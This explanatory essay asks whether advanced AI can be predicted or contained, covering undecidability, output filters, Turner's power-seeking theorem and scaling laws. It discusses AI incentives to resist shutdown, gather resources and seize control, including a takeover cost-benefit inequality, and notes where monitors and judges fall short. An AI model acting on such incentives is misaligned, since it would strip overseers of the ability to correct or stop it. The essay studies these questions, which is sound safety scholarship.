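An AI that builds a smarter successor is in the same position as Deep Blue's programmers. It can't predict everything the successor would do, because if it could, the successor wouldn't be smarter. The general rule, which Arbital calls Vinge's Principle, is that less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. The designer therefore has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do.

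Soares and Fallenstein call this kind of reasoning "Vingean reflection". They compare a military drone with an artificial general that runs a whole war. Engineers might be able to verify that the drone's software always obeys certain rules of engagement. The general would have to invent strategies for situations nobody had listed, so anyone approving its design would need to understand how it chose its strategies.

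An AI might hope to take a short cut. It could reason that its successor thinks the way it does, that its own thinking is sound, and that the successor's must therefore be sound too. In formal logic, this leads to trouble. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb says that for any sufficiently strong mathematical system T,

$$\text{if } T\vdash(\Box P\to P),\ \text{then } T\vdash P$$

Here ⊢ means "proves", and □P means that T can prove P. So if T can prove "if T can prove P, then P is true", it can also prove P. A system that could prove that all its own proofs are correct could prove □P → P for every P, including 0 = 1. It could then prove 0 = 1, which would make all its proofs worthless.

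An AI that relied on such proofs couldn't give general approval to a successor that used the same system. It could approve one with a weaker system, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. Soares and Fallenstein report partial solutions in simplified models, and say many of the same obstacles appear in early attempts to replace proof with probability.

This is probably not much of a barrier to an intelligence explosion. People build AI systems without proving that they are sound, and an AI could do the same if it thought the gamble worthwhile. But an AI with goals of its own would risk them each time it handed power to a successor it couldn't fully predict, so some AIs might be more cautious about improving themselves than Good's argument assumes. If people delegated the design work to an AI, they would depend on its judgment of a smarter system, and neither they nor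 the AI could check that judgment by working out everything the new system would do.

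## Do theorems about computation rule out predicting an AI?

Yampolskiy's proof that people can't predict a superintelligence depends on the machine being smarter than they are. Some impossibility results in computer science hold even if the predictor is far smarter than the program. In the 1930s, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church proved that no general method can answer certain questions about computer programs. Some writers conclude from such results that nobody could ever establish that a superintelligence is safe.

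### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A short program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop if it found one that isn't the sum of two primes. To know whether it ever stops, you would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unsolved since 1742. Running the program would give you the answer only if it stopped, because even after a year it could still stop the next day.

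The halting problem is to find a single method that works out, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Turing's proof that there is no such method goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that a program H always gives the right answer in a finite time.
2. Someone could then write a program Q that takes the code of any program P and uses H to find out whether P would stop if it received its own code as input. If H's answer is yes, Q goes into an endless loop. If H's answer is no, Q stops.
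3. Now give Q its own code. If H's answer is that Q stops, Q loops forever. If H's answer is that Q never stops, Q stops.
4. H is wrong either way, so H can't exist.

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) compare H to a library catalogue that lists whether each book will ever have a sequel. The catalogue is bound to be wrong about an author who looks up her book's entry and does the opposite.

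In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended the result by proving that no general method can decide a yes-or-no question about what programs compute, unless the answer is the same for every program. For example, no method can tell for every program whether it accepts exactly one password. Rice's theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as how long it is.

### From a harm-checker to a halting-checker

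Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply these results to AI. They imagine a checker that takes any program and any input and always works out correctly whether running the program would harm people. They then show that it could solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program T and input I.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then does something that certainly harms people.
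3. T runs in isolation and harms nobody, so HaltHarm harms people if T stops, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
4. Give the code of HaltHarm to the harm-checker without running it. If the verdict is "harmful", T stops. If it is "harmless", T never stops.
5. This would work for every T and I, which Turing proved impossible, so the harm-checker can't exist.

Nobody would want to build HaltHarm, but Alfonseca and colleagues connect it to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligence could run any program a general-purpose computer can, and that it could harm people. A complete safety check would then have to cover every version of HaltHarm.

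They add that people might not even know when a superintelligence had arrived, because by Rice's theorem no general method can decide whether a program is intelligent. But the theorem also rules out a general method for deciding whether a program plays good chess, and people still found out that Deep Blue was good at chess by playing against it.

The first version of the paper, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), claimed that containment is impossible in principle. The published version claims this only of "total containment", and allows that approximate methods might make the error rate as small as anyone likes, though never zero. This is a large concession, because an AI company that could reduce the chance of a catastrophic mistake to one in a trillion would have solved the problem for most purposes.

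### "Every program" and "this program"

The theorem rules out a checker V for which

$$\text{for every program } P,\ V(P)\text{ is correct}$$

but developers usually want to know about one program, the one they are about to run. For any single program and input, a correct checker trivially exists. Either a checker that always answers "harmful" is right, or one that always answers "harmless" is. The hard part is knowing which, and for that people need evidence or a proof about the program itself.

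Jaime Sevilla and John Burden, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, make a similar point in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem. Sevilla and Burden argue that writing a program that is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort.

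It can also be hard or impossible to prove whether a particular program ever stops. For example, a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics will never stop if the axioms are consistent, but Gödel's work implies that this can't then be proved from those axioms. Alfonseca and colleagues give less contrived examples called busy beavers. A busy beaver writes the most symbols of all the simple machines of its size that eventually stop. The record-holder with five internal states runs for 47,176,870 steps, and in 2021 nobody had settled whether about 40 other five-state machines ever stop. A six-state machine found in 2010 runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps. Alfonseca and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that a superintelligence, which would be vastly more complicated, would be even harder to check.

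In 2024, an online collaboration completed a computer-checked proof that settled which five-state machines halt and confirmed the old record. A program's size is also a poor guide to how hard it is to analyze. Researchers singled these machines out from trillions because they behave so strangely. A payroll program is far larger but much easier to reason about.

The theorem applies just as much to ordinary software. As Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, no method can decide for every program whether it will always behave like a calculator, yet people build reliable calculators. Programmers have even proved that some complicated software is correct, such as seL4, the core of an operating system, which has about 8,700 lines of C code. The proof took about 20 person-years and was complete by 2009.

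Alfonseca and colleagues argue that such proofs work only for highly restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligence would be written in a general-purpose language and take the state of the world as its input. But seL4 is also written in a general-purpose language, so that alone doesn't rule out a proof. The ability to run any program doesn't rule one out either. Operating systems have this ability, and later proofs about seL4 establish that a program running on it can't change memory it has no permission to change, whatever the program does. CSER suggests that engineers could instead build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

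However, "don't touch that memory" is much easier to define than "don't harm people". A proof also covers only what its writers thought to describe. In 2018, researchers revealed that many common processors leak secrets through tiny differences in timing, and the seL4 proofs had not covered timing.

### Refusing whatever nobody can prove safe

The theorem rules out a checker that approves all harmless programs and blocks all harmful ones, but it leaves room for an overcautious one. Suppose a checker spends a week looking for a proof that a program is harmless, approves the program if it finds one, and otherwise refuses. It always finishes, and if its definition of harm is right, it never approves a harmful program. It will refuse some harmless ones, but that may be acceptable. Many programming languages already work this way, rejecting some programs that would have run fine.

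A time limit also answers a complaint by Iyad Rahwan, one of Alfonseca's co-authors. In the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, he calls a containment algorithm unusable because it might never finish. The real danger is that a checker with a time limit would refuse every AI worth having, and that a company would then switch the checker off.

### Finite memory and provable parts

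Unlike Turing's machines, real computers have limited memory. A computer with M bits of memory has only 2ᴹ possible states. If it receives no new input and runs for more steps than that, it must have returned to an earlier state, and it will repeat itself forever. So in principle someone could find out whether it ever stops by running it for long enough. In practice this is impractical even for a tiny memory, because 300 bits, enough to store about 37 letters, have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states.

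Melo and colleagues accept that nobody can check an arbitrary AI, so they propose building AI from parts with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve those properties. There are infinitely many such systems, and each comes with a proof. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, gives this approach some support by pointing out that Rice's theorem concerns what a machine computes, not how it is built. The theorem therefore doesn't show that every desirable trait of a machine is impossible to check. But if the desired trait is that the machine's outputs never harm anyone, how it is built matters only as a means of preventing harmful outputs.

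An ordinary neural network passes its input once through a fixed number of layers, so it always finishes, which is one property that Melo and colleagues want. Since its input also has a fixed size, people could in principle test every possible input. But even a small black-and-white photograph of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades of grey, takes up 6,272 bits, so there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible photographs, far too many to test. It is more practical to divide the inputs into regions where the network follows a simple formula and check each region, but large networks also have far too many regions to check.

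Melo and colleagues' alternative is to filter the outputs. Let M be the network, i its input, and J a "judge" program that returns 1 if an output is acceptable. The filtered system is

$$F(i)=\begin{cases}M(i) & \text{if } J(i,M(i))=1\\ o^{+} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where o⁺ is a harmless standard reply. Everything that comes out of F satisfies the judge, whatever the network has learned.

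The guarantee is only as reliable as the judge, J. Melo and colleagues use the example of a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. A filter can easily guarantee that the output is between 0 and 1, but not that the picture shows a cat. To judge whether a chemical formula or a business plan will harm people, J would have to predict what happens when somebody uses it. A judge in 1930 would probably have approved chlorofluorocarbons. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty.

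The same problem limits their plan to build safe systems from proven parts. The parts of a neural network are mostly additions and multiplications. People can prove that these operations finish on time, but not that they are kind or honest, because an addition can't be either. Whether a trained network is helpful or dangerous depends on billions of numbers set by training, and nobody has a proven rule for telling from those numbers whether the network will behave well.

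Agents, which run a model repeatedly and act on the results, create another gap. Each action may pass the judge even though the series as a whole does harm, and the series may never end. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the system to stop after a fixed number of steps. This makes the question decidable, but they admit it doesn't make the system safe. The system could still do harm before the counter runs out.

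### Processes without a shortcut

Even if a program is certain to stop, running it may be the quickest way to learn what it will do. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility. Many calculations do have shortcuts. To find the weekday 1,000 days from now, you can count forward just 6 days, because 1,000 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 6.

Wolfram's best-known example of a process that seems to have no shortcut is called Rule 30. It starts with an endless row of white cells and one black cell. Each new row depends on the row above it:

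$$\text{new}=\text{left}\ \oplus\ (\text{centre or right})$$

Black counts as true, and ⊕ means that exactly one of the two sides is true. The column below the first black cell looks random. In 2019, Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether anyone can work out the column's millionth cell without doing roughly as much work as running the rule a million times.

Irreducibility matters more in practice than the halting problem, because it applies to programs that finish. If an AI's decisions are irreducible, people could predict them only by doing about as much computing as the AI does. Complexity theorists have proved that some problems have no large shortcut. Nobody has proved this about any particular AI's decisions, and a network's computation might be much simpler than its size suggests.

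Broad features can be predictable even when details aren't. We can tell without running Rule 30 that after 1,000 steps, every cell more than 1,000 places from the starting point is still white, because the pattern spreads by at most one cell per step. Yampolskiy quotes work by the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who found that some irreducible systems of this kind follow simpler rules when viewed at a larger scale, much as a gas has a predictable pressure although nobody can track its molecules. An AI that can send messages only through one monitored channel has a limit like the one on Rule 30's spread. But nobody knows whether continued human control can be predicted without the details.

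In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026), Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues nevertheless argue from undecidability and irreducibility that perfect alignment is impossible and that attempts to force it are futile. They propose relying on many AIs with different aims to keep any one from dominating. In ten ethical debates between language models, they found that open models changed their positions much more often than proprietary ones when provocative participants challenged them.

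The experiment shows that some models are easier to sway than others, but not that a mixture of them would be safe. The theoretical argument also undermines the proposal, because if nobody can predict what one advanced AI will do, nobody can predict that several will restrain each other. Even if perfect alignment is impossible, people may still be able to make misalignment rare.

### Is prediction the basic problem of AI safety?

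Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think predicting what AI systems will do is a more basic problem than giving them good values, because people can't know that an AI has good values without knowing what it will tend to do. They don't think looking at the AI's values instead avoids this problem. If those values are just a summary of how the AI behaves, knowing them already requires predicting its behaviour. If they come from training, they may not be the intended ones. A robot trained to find the red square in a maze might have learned to like red, and start painting the floor red once it has paint.

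They are right that evidence that an AI is safe has to be evidence about how it will behave. But prediction is essential only for knowing that an AI is safe, since an AI could have good values without anyone being able to prove it. It also doesn't follow that people must learn to predict AI before they can improve its design. Engineers can predict that a bridge will stand partly because they choose designs whose strength they can calculate.

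Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that their argument from deliberation doesn't rule out predictions that are merely very probable. They reply that when the stakes are this high, a prediction needs a proven margin of error. This is a demanding standard. If an AI passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate p is given by

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

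Showing that an AI fails less than once in a million uses would take about three million tests without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble real use, which is hard to arrange for a situation that has never occurred, such as an AI's first real chance to seize power.

They also cite the "good regulator" theorem, according to which any good controller of a system must contain a model of it. They infer that a machine able to control a superintelligence would have to be about as complex, and perhaps as dangerous. This seems too strong, because how detailed the model has to be depends on what you want to control. A thermostat can keep a room at a steady temperature using a single temperature reading as its model, although controlling something that works against you is much harder.

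Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that the burden of proof lies with those who want to build very capable AI, and that if nobody can meet it, safety research should turn to preventing such systems from being built. The theorems add little to this argument. Nobody can yet prove a margin of error for how a large trained network will behave in unfamiliar situations, and that alone would give anyone who accepts this standard of proof a reason to hold back, even if a method might be found next year.

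## If its actions are unpredictable, can the outcome still be foreseen?

Many people who fear superintelligence say that nobody could control such a system, partly because nobody could predict what it would do. They also predict that it would kill everyone. Critics ask how anyone can foresee that outcome if the system's actions are unpredictable.

*Wizards and prophets of AI*, an essay on the Progress Forum, treats this as the deepest disagreement in the debate. The "prophets", such as Yudkowsky, think the danger follows from the nature of intelligence, because the more intelligent party always ends up in control. The "wizards" think there are too many unknowns for anyone to forecast the result with confidence, which would also rule out confidence in a good outcome.

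### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that some predictions about the future are "hard calls" and others are "easy calls". *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Lincoln Quirk's review of their book, quotes their main examples. If you drop an ice cube into hot water, nobody can predict where each molecule will be ten minutes later, but the ice will almost certainly melt. Nobody knows which lottery numbers will win, but your ticket will almost certainly lose. *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the book's website, applies the distinction to chess, where only the winner is an easy call.

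So the two claims don't contradict each other. You can be sure of a result without knowing any of the details if nearly all the possible details lead to it and you have some reason to think the exceptions are unlikely. With ice, well-tested physics provides that reason. In the British Lotto, where players pick six numbers from 59, a ticket has about one chance in 45 million because the machine is built to make every combination equally likely. If somebody had rigged the machine, you couldn't work out a ticket's chance of winning by counting the combinations.

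People know a chess program's goal. The forecast of extinction instead rests on the claim that nearly all the goals a superintelligence might have would end badly for people. This makes it much more like a forecast about the lottery, so it depends on how likely each goal is.

Quirk objects that the comparison with physics implies the certainty of a natural law. The easy calls he collected from the book include the claims that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, that it will not dutifully serve its creators, and that it will leave no survivors. He accepts the first but is less sure of the other two. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that easy calls can fail. In 1972, anyone would have predicted that the flight attendant Vesna Vulović would die when her plane broke up at about 10,000 metres, but she survived.

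A harsher review, Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, objects that the book assumes its conclusion by defining intelligence as both predicting and steering the world. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a traffic jam without clearing it. This is a good reason not to infer dangerous behaviour from the word "intelligence", but it is less reassuring about the systems companies are building, because they want AI that acts. The review also claims that the parts of AI agents that plan and set goals are traditional, interpretable software. That looks wrong after July 2026, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face using a plan that nobody at the company wrote.

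### Intelligence without wisdom

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that we cannot assume a superintelligence would be wise enough to want good things. Under his orthogonality thesis, it could in principle have a final goal as pointless as counting the grains of sand on a beach.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be superb at arranging for all his suffering to fall on Tuesdays. Similarly, Bostrom thinks that even if moral truths exist and motivate everyone who fully understands them, a machine might plan brilliantly but lack whatever it takes to understand them.

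He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. *Arguing Orthogonality, published form*, on LessWrong, defends a narrower version of the thesis. It argues first that superintelligent agents with almost arbitrary goals could exist in our universe. Second, if people can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals. Third, this is also true of any superintelligence they could build, directly or through other machines.

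The orthogonality thesis is about which goals an intelligent system could have. Those goals may not be equally likely, just as a factory can paint a car any colour but most new cars are white, black or grey. The thesis therefore removes one reason for optimism, that intelligence brings goodness with it, without showing that bad goals are likely.

### Bostrom's three grounds for prediction

Bostrom didn't conclude that a superintelligence would be unpredictable. He suggested three ways to predict what it would pursue.

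If designers are competent enough to give a superintelligent AI a stable goal of their choosing, we can predict, perhaps even before they build it, that it will pursue that goal. We can predict in the same way that a chess program will try to win. This method is of little use if developers can't reliably choose the goals their training produces.

A superintelligence might also inherit its motives from a person. Bostrom described a detailed emulation of a human brain, later enhanced, and warned that the copying or the enhancement could corrupt its values. Language models fit this idea much less closely, because they learn from human writing and are not copies of anyone's brain.

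His third way, instrumental convergence, requires the least knowledge of the AI. Some means are useful for almost any end, so we may be able to predict that an AI will pursue them without knowing its final goal. A more intelligent agent should also be better at noticing which means would help it, so these predictions should become more reliable as AI improves.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro defined "drives" as tendencies that will be present in advanced AI "unless explicitly counteracted". He later summarized his argument about survival in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016): if your goal is to play good chess, and you can't play when you are turned off, you should try to stay on. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes a similar line from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, "you can't fetch coffee if you're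 dead".

Bostrom dislikes the word "drive", because it suggests an urge. People don't have a drive to fill in their tax returns, but most of them do it, since not doing it would get in the way of other things they want. He lists five convergent means:

- staying in existence
- keeping one's present final goals
- becoming more intelligent
- improving one's technology
- acquiring resources

Each has exceptions. An agent might change its own goals so that others would trust it to keep a bargain. It might also stop needing some of its intelligence, like the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain. An agent with no easy way to get or use more resources may not bother with them. Bostrom also says nobody fully understands how the presence of rival superintelligences would change the reasoning. Even where the argument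 works, he thinks it lets us predict only that an AI will pursue these means, not which actions it will take.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that an algorithm's goal has no meaning outside the set of options its designers defined. A chess program searches through chess moves, and "stop the humans from unplugging me" isn't one of them. The objection is right about ordinary chess programs, and Omohundro's sentence makes the step from a chess goal to self-defence look easier than it is. But the objection doesn't apply to an agent that can send emails, run programs and rent computers, because some of its options affect whether it keeps running.

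### Turner's theorem

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares called the early arguments "primarily philosophical" in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* and tried to express them mathematically. The best-known attempt is *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019).

A small example contains the main idea. An AI can let people switch it off, which leads to one end state, or it can stay on and settle in any of three others. It will head for whichever end state it values most. If each of the four is equally likely to be its favourite, then staying on is the better choice in three cases out of four. With n end states open to it while it runs, the share is

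$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

so with 99 of them it would be 99%.

The theorem doesn't require the AI's values to be drawn at random. Any four different values, such as 10, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 orders. The 10 falls on "switched off" in six of them and on one of the other states in 18, and the same is true of the largest number in any such set. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" goals favour staying on, they mean most of these orderings, and they proved that at least half do. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a follow-up paper, raised this to at least three-quarters for an example like this one. It also suggested that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best to die immediately.

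The main theorem has several conditions:

1. The world has a finite number of states and actions, and the agent can see which state it is in.
2. The agent always acts optimally for its goal.
3. It cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future.
4. The larger set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of the smaller one, which means that swapping some labels would turn the smaller set into part of the larger.
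5. Neither set shares any states with the other long-run outcomes that would be best for some goal.

Other results in the paper apply to agents that give more weight to the near future, but these results depend on symmetries that real environments seldom have. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that in most real tasks the agent can observe only part of the world, and that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal. They still expect the main conclusions to hold. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents will tend to gather resources at the expense of everyone else.

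Their definition of power helps to show how large the incentive is. A state gives an agent power if the agent can expect to do well from there, averaged over many possible goals. Suppose the value of each end state is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent with only one end state open to it expects a value of 1/2. With two it can pick the better one and expects 2/3, and with k it expects

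$$\frac{k}{k+1}$$

Going from one option to three therefore adds 0.25, while going from 99 to 100 adds about 0.0001. Such an agent would have a good reason to avoid being switched off but hardly any reason to collect its hundredth option, so a slight drawback would be enough to deter it. But this result depends on the ceiling of 1. An AI that valued every extra paperclip equally would gain as much from its second factory as from its first.

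### Which goals count as "most"?

Counting reshufflings gives each one equal weight, although training doesn't pick goals by shuffling. Turner and colleagues note in the original paper that some reshufflings may be more likely than others in practice. Turner has since warned more strongly against using the theorem to predict what trained systems will do.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that we can learn very little about any actual agent from the reshufflings, because an actual agent acts on the values it has. If a canteen serves one kind of soup and nine kinds of gravel, nine-tenths of the reshufflings of a diner's preferences would have her eat gravel. Yet it is no surprise that she wants soup, because we know how people come to like food. We know much less about how an AI comes to have its goals, but developers try to train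 it to accept shutdown. That gives some reason to expect fewer shutdown-resisting goals than the count implies, though how well such training works is a separate question.

Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how one divides the world into states. Suppose engineers replace the "off" state with what he calls Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the AI can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland has 97 end states and the rest of the world has three, then by Turner's reasoning the AI should enter Dreamland in 97% of cases, and the danger is easy to avoid. Thorstad accepts the objection that a sensible AI would see little difference between counting one flock of sheep and counting another. But such an AI may also see little difference between Dreamland and being switched off, and then we cannot predict what it will do from the number of states alone.

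The states outside Dreamland seem to differ in ways that matter to many goals, such as how many factories or hospitals there are. A defender of convergence could point to these differences, and they are why the informal argument about coffee is more convincing than the counting argument. But this defense relies on an assumption about what the AI's goals are likely to concern.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid counting goals. It argues that people's ability to override an AI that persists over time is a disadvantage to that AI whatever it wants. One exception would be an AI whose main aim was to do what people want, since it would learn something useful from an override. The paper also concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size isn't enough to make a prediction.

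### From useful power to world domination

Thorstad thinks the usual argument for catastrophe runs together three different claims. The first is that power would help agents with many different goals. The second is that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue power. The third, which is required for catastrophe, is that they will pursue so much of it that humanity would permanently lose control if they succeeded. The third doesn't follow from the first two. Hardly anyone who wants a salary also wants to rule the world. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

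He adds that a proof about avoiding shutdown might help to explain why people couldn't just turn off an AI that was already trying to disempower humanity. It doesn't show that an AI would try to do that in the first place.

In "Instrumental Divergence", the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks what an agent would choose if its desires were picked at random. He finds that it would be biased towards some choices but not guaranteed to make them. Thorstad reports that Gallow accepts that a superintelligent agent may tend to keep its options open, but doubts that disempowering people would help it do so. In a world without people, an AI would have fewer agents to deal with, and could do none of the things it might have wanted to do with them.

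Gallow is right that eliminating people closes off some of an AI's options. But people who can switch the AI off threaten all of its options, so an AI that cared mainly about keeping them open might still prefer to remove people's ability to switch it off. It could do that without killing anyone, which would leave humanity alive but disempowered.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends the modest claim that the thesis contains "a non-trivial grain of truth". An agent with scruples, like Thorstad outside the bank, is harder to predict from its incentives alone, but it may still be more likely on balance to choose options that give it more power. The paper distinguishes seeking power from disempowering others, but argues that in some circumstances an agent that seeks power will also disempower others to some extent. It adds that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligence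 seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. Quirk similarly thinks nobody should build a superintelligence whether the chance of disaster is 10% or 90%. These are good arguments for caution, but making them means abandoning the claim that the outcome is easy to predict.

### Amodei's objection

Amodei criticises a version of the argument based on training. It holds that because developers train AI on a huge variety of tasks, and power helps with nearly all of them, the AI learns a general habit of seeking power and applies it to the real world. He calls this a vague conceptual argument that people mistake for proof. In his experience, people who don't build AI systems every day badly underestimate how often clean-sounding stories about these systems turn out to be wrong, especially stories about what a model will generalise from its training.

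He objects most to the hidden assumption that an AI must pursue one narrow, coherent goal by whatever means work best. Anthropic's researchers have found that its models are psychologically much more complicated than that. In his account, a model picks up many humanlike motives and characters, or "personas", from human writing. Later training mostly selects among these personas instead of giving the model an entirely new goal. It can also teach the model how to carry out a task, so the model doesn't have to work out its methods from the goal alone.

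This is close to Bostrom's idea of inheritance, and it gives some reason to expect an AI with scruples. But human writing also includes many tyrants, and Amodei accepts that a model could have a power-hungry persona without first reasoning that it should seek power. His evidence comes from models well short of superintelligence, and he runs a company that sells them. He notes that models stay coherent for longer as they get better at long tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that training an AI to succeed at hard problems will teach it to push past obstacles, because doing so leads to success. If so, the messiness of today's models could be temporary.

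Amodei doesn't think any of this makes AI safe. Models have developed many strange behaviours that nobody intended, and he expects some of these to be persistent and focused, and some of those to be destructive. A model might learn rebellion from science fiction, decide that people deserve to die for how they treat animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game where it must eliminate the other players. He therefore considers misalignment a real risk, though not one that first principles show to be inevitable or even probable. None of his examples depends on instrumental convergence, so refuting Turner's theorem would not rule them out.

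### What the AI would have to gain

Whether an incentive to seek power would lead to a takeover depends on what weighs against it. Suppose an AI is deciding whether to seize control from people. Let p be its chance of success, G what it would gain compared with cooperating, L what it would lose by failing, and D how much it minds overriding people. An AI that weighed these up would make the attempt if

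$$pG>(1-p)L+D$$

With L at 100 and D at 10, an AI with an even chance of success would need a gain of more than 120. If its chance rose to 99%, a gain of just over 11 would be enough. As an AI becomes more powerful, the risk of failure stops restraining it, and the gain it needs depends almost entirely on D. Bostrom makes the same point with the example of an AI that only wants to calculate the digits of pi. It might treat people well for as long as that produced more digits, and turn on them as soon as it didn't.

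Thorstad describes two ways an AI's values could be bad enough to lead to catastrophe. The AI might give far too little weight to people losing control, which makes D too small. Or it might value some other goal so highly that the potential gain outweighs this concern, which makes G too large. The second problem is much more likely if the goal has no natural limit.

Bostrom argues that even a limited goal might not be safe. An AI told to make 32 paperclips could acquire resources forever to keep checking that it really had made 32. He adds that this holds only if acquiring more resources has no downside the AI cares about and it has nothing better to do. Each check is worth less than the one before, so even a small downside would eventually stop it.

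The forecasts that people make about superintelligence therefore differ greatly in how much they assume:

| Prediction | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| It will have some reason to avoid being switched off | It has an unfinished goal that being switched off would hinder |
| It will gather more resources than its task obviously needs | Extra resources still help, and getting them costs it little |
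| It will override people to get them | It expects to succeed, and the gain outweighs whatever concern it has for people |
| It will leave people powerless or dead | It keeps gaining from taking more, gives people very little weight, and nobody can stop it |

The prediction about being switched off is almost an easy one to make for any AI that plans ahead, but it identifies only a reason to avoid shutdown, and training might give the AI a stronger reason to comply. The prediction about resources is plausible for AI with large, open-ended projects. Predicting that an AI will override people requires knowing how much it cares about them, which neither the orthogonality thesis nor Turner's theorem can determine.

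Yudkowsky and Soares consider human extinction easy to predict because they think only a tiny share of the goals an AI might end up with leave room for people. They may be right about the share, but it is a good guide to the outcome only if training doesn't strongly favour goals that leave room for people.

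## Can the capabilities of future AI be forecast?

An AI with bad values can do only as much harm as its capabilities allow, so it matters whether developers can forecast those capabilities before building it. Developers are already very good at forecasting a future language model's average error in predicting text, but using that error to forecast what the model will be able to do is much harder.

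### Scaling laws

Developers train a language model mainly by having it predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a vast amount of text. The model assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next. Its loss is the average of −ln p, so higher probabilities give a lower loss.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls smoothly as developers add data, computing power or parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. For computing power C, the relation is roughly

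$$L\propto C^{-0.05}$$

with the exponent as *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) gives it. Ten times the computing power therefore cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving it would take about a million times as much.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula that treats size and data separately:

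$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which isn't zero because most sentences could continue in several ways. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training. A and B set the size of these terms, and α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

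The team then used its fits to predict that a much smaller model than DeepMind's Gopher, trained on much more text, would do better for the same computing power. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The team built Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the team's published constants (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28), the formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla did beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, although it was more than four times the size of the largest model in the fit.

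Kaplan's team, which derived the older law, recommended that developers with ten times the computing power make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended multiplying both by about 3.2. They attributed the disagreement partly to Kaplan's team using one training schedule for every model and training mostly very small models. Both teams' curves were smooth, so smoothness alone didn't show which one to extrapolate.

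### Lower loss and sudden abilities

The formula gives a typical probability for the correct token of just under 14% for Gopher and just over 14% for Chinchilla. Yet Chinchilla scored more than seven points higher on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, most of which contains little arithmetic, for example, so a model could learn arithmetic with hardly any change in its loss.

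*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so it could not be predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on three-digit addition, and scores rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters.

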